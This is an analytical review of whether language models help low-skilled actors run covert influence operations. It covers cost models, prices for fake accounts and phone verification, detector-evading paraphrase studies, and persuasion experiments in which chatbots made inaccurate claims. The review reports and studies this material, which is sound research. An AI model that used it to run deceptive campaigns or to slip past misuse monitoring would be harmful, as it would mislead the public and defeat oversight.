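# Uplift from language models to influence operations by low-skilled actors

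## Influence operations, low-skilled actors and the meaning of uplift

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change what an audience believes or does while hiding or misstating who is behind it. Examples include a government paying staff to pose as ordinary voters on Facebook, or an advertising agency inventing a local newspaper to praise a client. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines these operations by their covert or deceptive methods, regardless of who runs them and whether or not the content is true. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines disinformation, by contrast, as the deliberate spreading of false information. Some operators want to persuade people, some want to stir up those who already agree with them, and some only want to fill the conversation with noise so that an awkward story gets less attention.

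Language models are computer programs that produce text on request, and most people know them as chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. An AI agent is a language model that also uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal without a prompt for each one. The worry is that these systems let people with little skill, money or staff run influence operations they could not otherwise have run. Checking that claim requires knowing what an operation involves and what those people could have done without the systems.

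### The stages of an operation

Investigators divide influence operations into steps to find points where they can stop them. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, list ten, from acquiring accounts to surviving a takedown, and note that an operator may skip some of them. They include only what an investigator can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, which may be why they have no phase for writing the content or reviewing the results. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework*, an open-source catalog of what manipulators and defenders do, covers both. Booz Allen's *Beyond the Kill Chain* lists developing content and assessing effectiveness among the DISARM tactics. Together, the two schemes yield six stages that matter for a small operator.

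The operator begins by choosing an audience. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization in Saint Petersburg whose staff posted under false names, tracked the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and how many comments each post drew. Someone then has to write the content, and small mistakes can reveal that the writer is foreign. Goldstein and colleagues mention misused idioms and a backtick where a native writer would have typed an apostrophe.

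To post the content, the operator invents identities, called personas, and gets accounts for them. An account usually requires an email address or a phone number, and a persona looks more convincing if it also appears on other platforms. The operator then distributes the content. Nimmo and Hutchins separate targeted engagement, such as buying ads or emailing journalists, from an indiscriminate "post and pray" approach. Their example of the latter is a Russian operation that posted a blog about European politics on a forum for the Pakistani civil service.

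Platforms remove fake accounts, so operators who want to last must evade detection and replace what they lose. After Meta blocked the first fake news domains of the Russian operation Doppelganger, its operators created hundreds more. The last task is to measure the operation's effect. Former employees cited by Nimmo said the Internet Research Agency counted its own posts and their likes. To find out whether anyone had changed their mind, it would have needed repeated opinion polls.

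A chatbot's help is uneven across these stages. It writes readily. It does not come with phone numbers, established accounts or followers.

### Actors, behavior and content

Researchers also often sort the same material by actors, behavior and content. François (2019) proposed this division in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* because different groups were focusing on different parts of the problem: the American public on who the trolls were, technology companies on how accounts behaved, and governments on what the posts contained. Manipulative actors run campaigns knowingly and conceal their identity and intent. Deceptive behavior covers the techniques, from automated accounts to paid engagement, that exaggerate a campaign's reach to make a few people look like many. Harmful content is the posts themselves.

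Astroturfing, which means making an organized campaign look like spontaneous public opinion, shows why the division is useful. Each message may express an unremarkable opinion, with the deception entirely in the behavior. A language model could therefore affect more than the text of posts. It could write the code that schedules posts from a hundred accounts, or bring in actors who would never have tried before. Goldstein and colleagues organized their 2023 forecast around these possibilities.

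François's paper, however, is about well-funded military, intelligence and campaign organizations, and it explicitly excludes the lone amateur at home. The debate about chatbots is largely about whether that amateur should now be included. Later writers have added letters to the scheme. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposes distribution, while Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds degree and effect. These additions are sensible because a campaign can have a manipulative actor, deceptive behavior and harmful content and still have no readers.

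### What a low-skilled actor lacks

A low-skilled actor is a person or small group lacking one or more of the writing, language, technical or organizing skills that an operation needs. A chatbot may supply one of these skills but leave the operator still lacking another.

A language model can help an influence operation publish in foreign languages without bringing it readers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a French advertising agency that used the chatbot to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement.

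The evidence on coding looks similar. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build dashboards to manage about a thousand fake accounts in a campaign aimed at Malaysia, but Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign spread into authentic communities. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude for some management tasks, asking it for job descriptions, rubrics for grading staff and advice on whom to fire. That operation's audience came from an FM radio station that was already on the air.

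Writing and local knowledge are hard to hand over completely to AI. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes a network, very likely based in China, that almost certainly used AI to summarize articles from Chinese state television and hide where they came from. The summaries were flowery and full of emojis, and some of the pictures still carried the broadcaster's logo. Another pro-China operation used AI to create American personas who discussed American politics, but their scripts contained many grammatical errors. Generating the personas had not given the operators the separate skill of talking like Americans.

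These operators were all companies or state-linked groups with their own staff, not amateurs. The cases illustrate which tasks a model can take over, but they provide little evidence of how far a beginner would get.

Lack of skill also differs from lack of money or staff. A fluent writer who works alone is short of time, and a model can save some of it. A rich client who cannot write in the target language has never needed a chatbot, because writers are for hire. In 2020 the Internet Research Agency ran a fake news site called PeaceData and, as Nimmo and Hutchins record, recruited unwitting native-language authors and a professional translator, and paid contributors through PayPal. For an operator who has the skills but no money, a chatbot subscription may replace a writer's wages, but the operator would still have to pay for advertisements.

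### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with a language model than with the best alternative available without it:

uplift = outcome with the model − outcome at the baseline

The baseline for uplift is what the same actor could do without the model, using web search, templates, translation tools or hired labor. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, use nearly the same baseline of open-source documents, search engines and commodity software. They recommend that experimenters test people with ordinary tools, the AI by itself, and people working with the AI. The AI-only condition is easy to overlook but informative here, because if the model alone does as well as a novice using it, the novice is just passing along the model's work.

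Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the two outcomes rather than subtract them. A ratio is easy to read, but it becomes infinite whenever the unaided person can do nothing, which they treat as a warning of a new capability. That is reasonable for synthesizing a virus, where the whole danger lies in going from zero to one. It is less helpful for propaganda, because an operator who goes from no Portuguese posts to one has the same infinite ratio as an operator who goes from none to ten thousand. Subtracting the outcomes shows the size of the change.

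Not everyone uses "uplift" in this sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting definitions: a RAND paper counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute meant the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for changes between versions of a model. Anthropic, writing about operations it has caught, means how much more harm was done with AI than would have been done without it. Reports of "uplift" may therefore measure different things.

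Even with uplift defined, whether a language model provides it depends largely on the baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give an example from biology in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information is already on the internet. Researchers who agree on every fact can reach opposite conclusions if one compares the model with nothing and the other compares it with a search engine. The baseline may also be another model. For example, one can ask whether a company's chatbot adds anything for someone who could download an open-weight model, which runs outside its developer's monitoring. That is a different question from whether language models help at all.

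Creating a baseline without AI now takes some effort. In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the control group had internet access, and the researchers had to use firewalls to block AI tools, including the automatic summaries on search pages.

### Output, reach and changed beliefs

Measuring uplift also requires choosing which outcome to compare with and without the model. *IO Factory* (2026), a system for simulating influence campaigns, distinguishes four events: an operator creates content, the platform makes it visible, a person encounters it, and that person's beliefs change or stay the same. Uplift at one stage does not necessarily lead to uplift at the next.

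Suppose an operator who posts by hand switches to a language model and posts ten times as much. The platform removes a larger share of the new posts because they resemble one another, and the remaining ones are duller and compete for the same readers.

| Invented figures, per day | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Items posted | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that survives removal | 80% | 40% |
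| Real views per surviving item | 20 | 5 |
| Real views in total | 1,600 | 2,000 |

Output has risen tenfold, by 900 items, and reach has risen by a quarter, or 400 views. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI had multiplied the operator's propaganda by ten, even if a platform saw almost no change in its reach. If the survival rate fell a little further, to 30%, the operator would get 1,500 views, which is fewer than without AI.

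The uplift again depends on the baseline. Suppose the operator could afford to hire two helpers of equal ability. Posting by hand at the old rates, the three would produce 300 items and get 4,800 views, so the model's uplift in reach is negative compared with hiring helpers. For an operator with no money to hire anyone, the uplift is still 400 views.

More views do not necessarily change more minds. If one view in 1,000 changed somebody's mind before, the operator was changing 1.6 minds a day. If the machine-written posts are slightly less convincing and change one mind in every 1,250 views, the operator still changes 1.6 a day despite the gain in reach. If the model writes more persuasively than the operator did, the number of minds changed could grow by more than reach did.

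Outsiders can rarely observe whether an influence operation changed people's beliefs. Instead they count clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues call inadequate proxies for social influence. Changed beliefs are also the wrong test when an operator only wants to distract people, because the operation can succeed without persuading anyone.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually cannot measure changes in belief while an operation is live, so Nimmo proposed that they track how far its content travels. The investigator first finds the insertion point, the community where the operator planted the message, and then looks for breakout moments, when the message spreads organically into a community it had not reached before. The resulting Breakout Scale has six categories.

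| Category | What it requires | An example from the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A 2017 Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Breakout on one platform, or many platforms with no breakout | A pro-China network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| Three | Breakouts on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media reported it |
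| Four | Pickup by mainstream media | An Iranian fake website whose story about Qatar's World Cup Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Amplification by a celebrity or politician | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syria's White Helmets rescue group |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 hack and leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

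An operation's rating can rise or fall over time. The Internet Research Agency was near the top of the scale in late 2016, but by October 2019 it was mostly confined to Instagram. Hostile coverage also counts toward the rating, because a newspaper article denouncing a fake account still exposes new readers to it.

Nimmo says the categories approximate an operation's potential impact and do not establish its actual impact. In May 2016, for example, the Internet Research Agency organized two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged one side to bring guns, which puts the operation in Category Six, the highest. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo argues that investigators should treat any call for violence as an imminent threat and downgrade it later if necessary. That rule is sound for deciding what to investigate first, but it makes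 the category a poor measure of how much an operation achieved.

The lower categories also need care, especially when assessing uplift. The invented operator above might stay in Category One after adopting a language model, because the scale does not count posts. But if the operator used the model to run the same failing campaign on three platforms, it would move up to Category Two even if it gained no readers.

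Anthropic now rates the operations it catches on this scale, and has pointed out the scale's limitations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also takes up this criticism, arguing that the scale suits operations that seek virality but fits badly when the operator builds relationships inside a community. A persona that spends months befriending a few dozen members of an online group may sway them considerably even if its messages never spread beyond that group.

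## Cost models and forecasts of what chatbots save a propagandist

One way to estimate uplift is to calculate how much money a chatbot would save an operator, which doesn't require catching one or recruiting volunteers for a study. These estimates are easy to check because anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and recalculate. They show what would make financial sense for an operator, which may differ from what operators actually do.

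### From GPT-2 to the 2023 forecast

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and faked social media posts. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

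Before releasing the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI staff monitored forums where people organize disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. Some people on the forums discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussion soon tapered off. OpenAI concluded that the lower tiers were a less immediate threat than it had thought. When it released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Six months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported no successful deployments among the low- and mid-skilled actors OpenAI had monitored.

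GPT-2 came without an easy interface, so using it took some programming. Solaiman and colleagues warned that such an interface could open the way to "otherwise unskilled actors", though they could not predict when one would arrive. ChatGPT now provides one, so the absence of amateur propagandists using GPT-2 in 2019 is weak evidence about whether amateurs use language models today.

The next major forecast, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, came in 2023 from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, after a workshop with 30 experts. It predicted that cheaper writing would attract more propagandists and favor firms that sell propaganda for hire. Operators would post more, test messages on several platforms at once and try new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with people one-on-one.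 The content would read more like a native speaker's and no longer contain the copied-and-pasted text that often gives operations away. Graphika later checked these predictions against operations it had investigated.

The forecast cited two cases as evidence that less talented trolls could already use these models. In one, a researcher trained a model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. In the other, a Harvard medical student submitted machine-written comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid program. Neither is a good example of a low-skilled actor, since the researcher could retrain a language model and the student could presumably have written the comments by hand. Both chose places that already had readers and did not require elaborate personas, and used the models to post in greater volume.

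### Musser's cost model

The forecast included a rough calculation of when a language model is cheaper than a human writer. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), by Musser, who co-wrote the forecast, developed the calculation into a full model. In this model, the operator needs many short posts and can pay people either to write them or to prompt a language model and review its drafts.

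| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41–$9.53 | $5.47 |
| L | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5–25 | 15 |
| α | How many times faster a person reviews a draft than writes a post | 2–10 | 6 |
| IC | Cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006–$0.024 | about $0.01 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable, if necessary after a light edit | varied freely | – |
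| λ | Chance, per draft, that the model's owner detects the misuse | varied freely | – |
| P | Cost to the operator of each detection | 0.5–2 hours' wages | 1.25 hours' wages |
| FC | One-off cost of setting up a private model | varied freely | – |

The wages and writing speeds come from reporting on Russian operations. The highest wage is from job advertisements for the Internet Research Agency, and the lowest is from a journalist who successfully interviewed at Cyber Front Z, a similar organization where employees had to write 200 comments a shift. The range for α comes from studies of programmers using AI to complete their code. This comparison is rather distant, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a propagandist has no equivalent test for whether a post will pass as the work of an ordinary American.

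The two costs are:

cost of a post written by hand = w / L

cost of a usable post with a model = (w / (αL) + IC) / p

The expression in brackets is the cost of producing and reviewing one draft. Dividing it by p accounts for the cost of the drafts the operator discards.

This example uses the midpoint estimates and assumes that 75% of the model's drafts are usable. A writer paid $5.47 an hour who produces 15 posts an hour costs 36.5 cents a post. The same person can review 90 drafts an hour, at a labor cost of 6.1 cents each. The model adds a cent per draft, for a total of 7.1 cents. Because one draft in four is discarded, each usable post costs 9.4 cents. The operator saves 27 cents a post, or 74%.

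To find the point at which the model starts to pay, set the two costs equal and solve for p:

break-even p = 1/α + (IC × L) / w

At the midpoint values, the break-even point is 19%. Musser's headline figure is 25% because he averaged over 10,000 random combinations of values, and slow reviewers raise the break-even point by more than fast ones lower it. In 95% of the combinations, it fell between 12% and 51%. Averaging also lowers the savings slightly, to just over 67% when three quarters of drafts are usable and up to 70% for a highly reliable model.

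Over a campaign of ten million posts, a model that produces usable drafts 75% of the time would save a propagandist about $3 million on average, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. In Twitter's published takedown data, which has large gaps, Musser found only three countries whose operations had exceeded ten million posts. Someone who needs 1,000 posts would save about $270 at the midpoint values.

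AI companies can make their models less attractive by watching for misuse and closing accounts. This adds the expected cost of getting caught to every draft:

cost of a usable post with a monitored model = (w / (αL) + IC + Pλ) / p

If the operator's only alternative is writing by hand, a company would have to detect about one draft in 25 to remove the incentive to use a model that is 75% reliable. Open-weight models change this considerably because nobody monitors them, and the operator can switch to one if monitoring becomes too much trouble. If both models produce usable drafts more than half the time and the open one is 90% as reliable as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, or under 2.5 cents each. In CSET's plain-language summary of the work, Musser estimated that a 1% chance of detection per draft might be enough to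 drive propagandists to open models.

This result applies to large operators, however. In one of Musser's scenarios, adapting an open model costs $600 and pays off only after roughly 130,000 posts, compared with using an equally good commercial model on which one draft in 1,000 is detected. An operator who needs fewer posts does better with the monitored chatbot, even after losing some accounts. Monitoring should therefore matter more to an amateur than to a government. This difference may be shrinking, since Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimates that a disinformation campaign can now run on consumer hardware. But setting up a model at home still takes some technical skill, and Musser suspects that propagandists often choose the easiest tool to use, even when another would be cheaper.

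### An unskilled reviewer

The reviewers in Musser's model could have written the posts themselves. Reviewing drafts takes judgment and a command of the language, and someone who lacks them must either work more slowly or approve worse drafts. Musser recognizes this trade-off in general terms, noting that a reviewer who spends longer editing makes more drafts usable but gets through fewer of them. Lack of skill is most likely to change α, the speed of review, and Musser finds that almost all the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from α.

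The first case is a careful reviewer who reads the target language poorly and checks every draft with a dictionary and a search engine. The table keeps the midpoint wage, the one-cent model cost and the 75% share of usable drafts, and compares the result with a hired writer who costs 36.5 cents a post. The review speeds in the last two rows are invented.

| Reviewer | Drafts reviewed per hour | Cost per usable post | Share of drafts that must be usable to break even |
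|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (α = 6) | 90 | $0.09 | 19% |
| Slow (α = 2) | 30 | $0.26 | 53% |
| Very slow (α = 1) | 15 | $0.50 | more than 100% |

The slow reviewer saves only about 30%, compared with 74% for the skilled one. The very slow reviewer would do better to hire the writer, no matter how good the model is.

A reviewer who is just as unskilled but in a hurry might glance at 90 drafts an hour and approve them all. Every draft would then count as usable, so the calculated cost would fall to 7.1 cents a post, less than the skilled reviewer's 9.4 cents. But a quarter of the posts would be bad, and Musser's model doesn't include the damage they do. A post with the wrong slang, or one that contains the chatbot's refusal to write it, can expose the account behind it. Musser mentions Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's refusals word for word.

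Better models ease this problem. If nearly every draft is good, approving everything does little harm, and the operator can do without a reviewer. Musser thought in 2023 that most campaigns would still need a person, except those that only wanted to distract people with noise. Two years later, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts built a system that wrote posts with GPT-4o, added pictures and video, and published them on every platform in their test without further human help. They describe it in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. At Musser's midpoint, content made without further human help costs about a cent a post. The test posts were deliberately non-political, though, and the researchers bought fake engagement for them, so the test did not establish whether real readers would have found them convincing.

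Fluency is also only part of what makes a post usable. A chatbot can write flawless Portuguese for an operator who doesn't speak it. But the operator still has to decide whether the post suits the forum, the persona and last week's argument, and may not be able to tell when the model gets this wrong.

The comparison with a hired writer may also be the wrong one for an amateur with no money, who saves time instead. At the midpoint speeds, 1,000 posts take about 67 hours to write by hand, 15 hours with a model and a skilled reviewer, and 44 hours with a model and the slow reviewer. For someone who can't write in the target language or pay someone who can, the baseline is the output of a free translation tool. Musser's cost model is not much help here, because it measures savings on posts that the operator would have produced anyway. It leaves out improvements in quality, which Musser acknowledges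 could be large for propagandists who write the target language badly. It probably understates how much a chatbot improves this person's output, while overstating the savings from reviewing drafts.

### Accounts, verification and paid amplification

Musser's model covers only the cost of producing posts. He notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. Since then, researchers have collected much better data on what accounts cost.

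Most platforms check a new user's phone number by texting it a code. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell the use of a number for this purpose, usually for a single registration. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index, COTSI, that tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index weights each price by the number of verifications available, so a vendor with little stock barely affects the average.

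University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price | Platform | Average price worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
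| Russia | $0.08 | Facebook | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. An operator can avoid these prices on Facebook by registering an account in a cheaper country and using it to post about an expensive one. WhatsApp and Telegram show the account's phone number, which reveals its country, so an operator there needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations drove up demand. For an account that costs a dollar, a 15% increase adds 15 cents, which is unlikely to deter anyone.

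Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). That is fair for the list prices, but some purchases fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Choosing a vendor therefore takes a little skill, because a buyer who pays for every attempt would spend about $1.24 per successful 26-cent verification with the first vendor and at most 29 cents with the second.

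Ready-made accounts are cheap too. Bergmanis-Korāts and his co-authors found average prices of around one euro cent on Instagram and X, 9 cents on Facebook and 72 cents on the Russian network VKontakte. They then bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 of their own posts and traced the engagement to about 30,000 fake accounts. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed about half of these accounts overall, the highest share since the experiments began. X had removed 82%, Facebook 39% and TikTok 4%.

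A buyer could get 156,000 views on X for €10. These views are fake, so they do not count as reach, but they can make a post look popular and may lead the platform's algorithm to show it to real people.

Advertising is different because the platform distributes the post. Using fake accounts, the NATO researchers spent €130 on advertisements and received 206,234 views, roughly 1,600 per euro. The advertisements got 200 likes, about one for every thousand views. The researchers spent another €121 on 17,442 fake comments on the same advertisements.

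### The cost that limits a small operator

Content is now one of a propagandist's smallest expenses. Puri puts the price of GPT-4 in early 2023 at $120 per million tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for text, and the price of the comparable GPT-4.1 at about one-fifteenth of that. If a post takes 40 tokens, as Musser assumes, 1,000 drafts would cost $4.80 at the first price and about 32 cents at the second. Images and video have also become cheap. In late 2025, according to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, €10 bought thousands of AI-generated images or hundreds of short videos.

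Further cuts in model prices will hardly change Musser's result. If the model in the worked example were free, the cost of a usable post would fall only from 9.4 cents to 8.1, because most of the expense is the reviewer's time.

At the average price, 100 American phone verifications cost $26. An amateur could therefore have 1,000 posts and 100 accounts for less than the price of a cheap phone, even after paying a reviewer. The main difficulty for a small operator is now gaining an attentive audience of real people, which this money does not buy. New accounts have no followers, purchased followers do not read the posts, and the operator has to start again whenever a platform removes an account that had begun to attract real readers.

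*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses simulations to estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. The paper concludes that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, because it was hard to get large numbers of people to engage with them, but it predicts that the risk will grow as more people use chatbots.

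Operators can avoid some of this cost by commenting on posts that already have an audience. The detection company Cyabra, which contributed an analysis to the NATO study, reports that newer fake accounts use AI to find popular posts by journalists and influencers and to write fitting comments underneath. Thousands of people who have never heard of the account may see such a comment, and it costs no more to write than any other. Cyabra did not measure how many people read these comments or changed their minds because of them. If the tactic works, it would lower the cost of reaching people, especially for amateurs, who have no audience of their own.

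## Experiments on how persuasive machine-written propaganda is

Cost models leave out whether a usable post persuades anyone who reads it. Experimenters measure this persuasive effect by showing machine-written text to one group of people and something else or nothing to another, then taking the difference between the two groups' opinions.

Researchers report persuasive effects in different units, so ranking their results against each other is risky. Some report the share of people who agree with a statement. Others ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the change in the average rating. Suppose everyone above 50 counts as agreeing. If one person in ten moves from 45 to 55 and the rest don't change, the share who agree rises by ten percentage points, but the average rating rises by only one point.

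### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, started with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as style examples, and had it write three new articles. They surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. Each respondent first rated the main claims on four of the topics without reading anything, which provided the control data, and then read one article on each of the other two.

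One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. Across all six topics, 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with their topic's claim, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles had 83% of the original propaganda's effect, even though nobody had checked them for anything but length.

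With some human help, the machine-written articles produced agreement rates not significantly different from that of the real propaganda. Agreement rose to 45.6% when a person read the 18 articles and discarded the two that missed the point, and to 46.4% when the prompt was rewritten in fluent English. With the rewritten prompt and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. But the researchers used the survey results to identify the best articles. A propagandist would have to guess which ones they were or pay for a survey, and some may have scored best by chance. The 52.7% is therefore better read as an upper limit than as the result to expect from good editing.

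GPT-3 would have given little or no extra persuasive power to the original propagandists, who could already write slightly more persuasive articles without it. Someone who could not write an English article at all would have gained a lot, although Goldstein and colleagues did not test what that person could have done with a translation tool. The real propaganda was also a modest standard to match, since only 52.4% of respondents thought it was well written and 38.7% found it trustworthy. Finally, a person who agrees with an obscure claim about Saudi Arabia a minute after reading it may be recalling the article more than expressing an opinion.

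### Paraphrased repetition

Influence operations often post the same short message from many accounts. Repetition can make a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. But identical posts look coordinated, and platforms can filter them out. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could solve this problem by rewording the message each time. They call the identical posts CopyPasta and the reworded ones AIPasta.

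The original messages came from two real Twitter campaigns, #StopTheSteal about the 2020 American election and #Plandemic about COVID-19. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase each message ten times, using a prompt of a few lines that told it to keep the length and meaning but change the words and their order. They showed 1,200 Americans ten posts per campaign. In the two repetition groups, seven of the ten carried the campaign's message.

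Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in the false claims across the whole sample. Compared with the control group, people who saw AIPasta thought the broad false narrative had slightly more public support. CopyPasta had no significant effect on this perception, but the difference between AIPasta and CopyPasta was not significant either. Only CopyPasta made people less willing to share the posts. AIPasta also raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats, but this analysis was not planned in advance.

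The advantage in avoiding detection is clearer. The paraphrases had a 44% more varied vocabulary, and five AI-text detectors did little better than chance at distinguishing them from the originals. One detector caught fewer than 5% of the #StopTheSteal paraphrases. An amateur could write the same prompt in a few minutes, so this uplift takes almost no skill. If paraphrasing evades detection on a live platform, more posts would stay up, though they wouldn't necessarily be more convincing. Platforms also look at how accounts behave, which paraphrasing does not change.

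### Why some chatbots persuade more than others

The 2023 forecast predicted that propagandists would also use chatbots to argue with people one at a time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on such conversations, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

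The researchers varied the size of the models, their training, their prompts and what they knew about the participant.

| Change | Extra effect (points out of 100) | What an operator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 | A larger model |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, with open-weight models | 2.32 | A second model, trained on 56,283 conversations, to score the drafts |
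| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 | The same scoring model |
| A prompt that calls for facts and evidence | 2.29 | A few more sentences of instructions |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 | Personal data |

Model size affected persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. That difference is larger than the gain the researchers estimate from using a hundred times as much computing power.

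Choosing among draft replies helped small models most. It raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. The model was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain.

Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and each additional claim went with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The prompt that called for facts worked by producing more of these claims, but more of them were wrong. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate with other prompts and 62% with the prompt that called for facts. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become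 more persuasive. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making more claims, and a propagandist could ignore them in a way an honest campaigner could not.

Personalization added less than half a point, surprisingly little given the attention political microtargeting has received. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. In its experiment, GPT-4o-mini debated people in writing on topics such as space tourism. In the most elaborate version, one AI agent tailored the argument to the person's demographics and personality, a second supplied statistics that it was free to invent, and a third wrote the reply. This version moved people in the intended direction 51% of the time, compared with 32% for a short article written by a human.

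However, the experiment had only 33 participants, so the margin of error puts the first figure anywhere from 34% to 68% and the second anywhere from 16% to 48%. The comparison also changes both the author and the format, because it sets an AI debate against a human-written article. An AI debate with no special instructions succeeded 43% of the time, and an AI-written article 46%. Personalization without the statistics did worse than either, at 34%. With so few participants, none of these differences is strong evidence, and the much larger British experiments are a better guide to what personalization adds.

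### The persuasive power a novice gets by default

An operator without training in persuasion would probably type something like the basic prompt in the British experiments, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. That prompt produced an effect of 8.34 points, which is 79% of the 10.60 points produced by the best prompt Hackenburg and colleagues found, one that called for facts. Some sophisticated prompts, such as those telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic one.

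With newer models, the expert prompt may have no advantage over a plain request that a novice could write. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments, in August and November 2025. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Half the chatbots got the same expert prompt, which calls for facts, and the other half got a plain request to persuade. On immigration in the first experiment, the plain prompt increased the share of people taking the chatbot's side by 21.0 percentage points and the expert prompt by 19.6. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.3 and 13.9. The expert prompt made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so, with an effect of 11.0 points compared with 20.4 for the plain prompt.

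Chatbots given the plain prompt were also more persuasive than professional material. In the first experiment, the chatbots moved opinion on immigration by 20.3 points, averaged over both prompts, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a person making the case. A year earlier, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which all three of these researchers also worked on, had found older Claude models about as persuasive as campaign ads.

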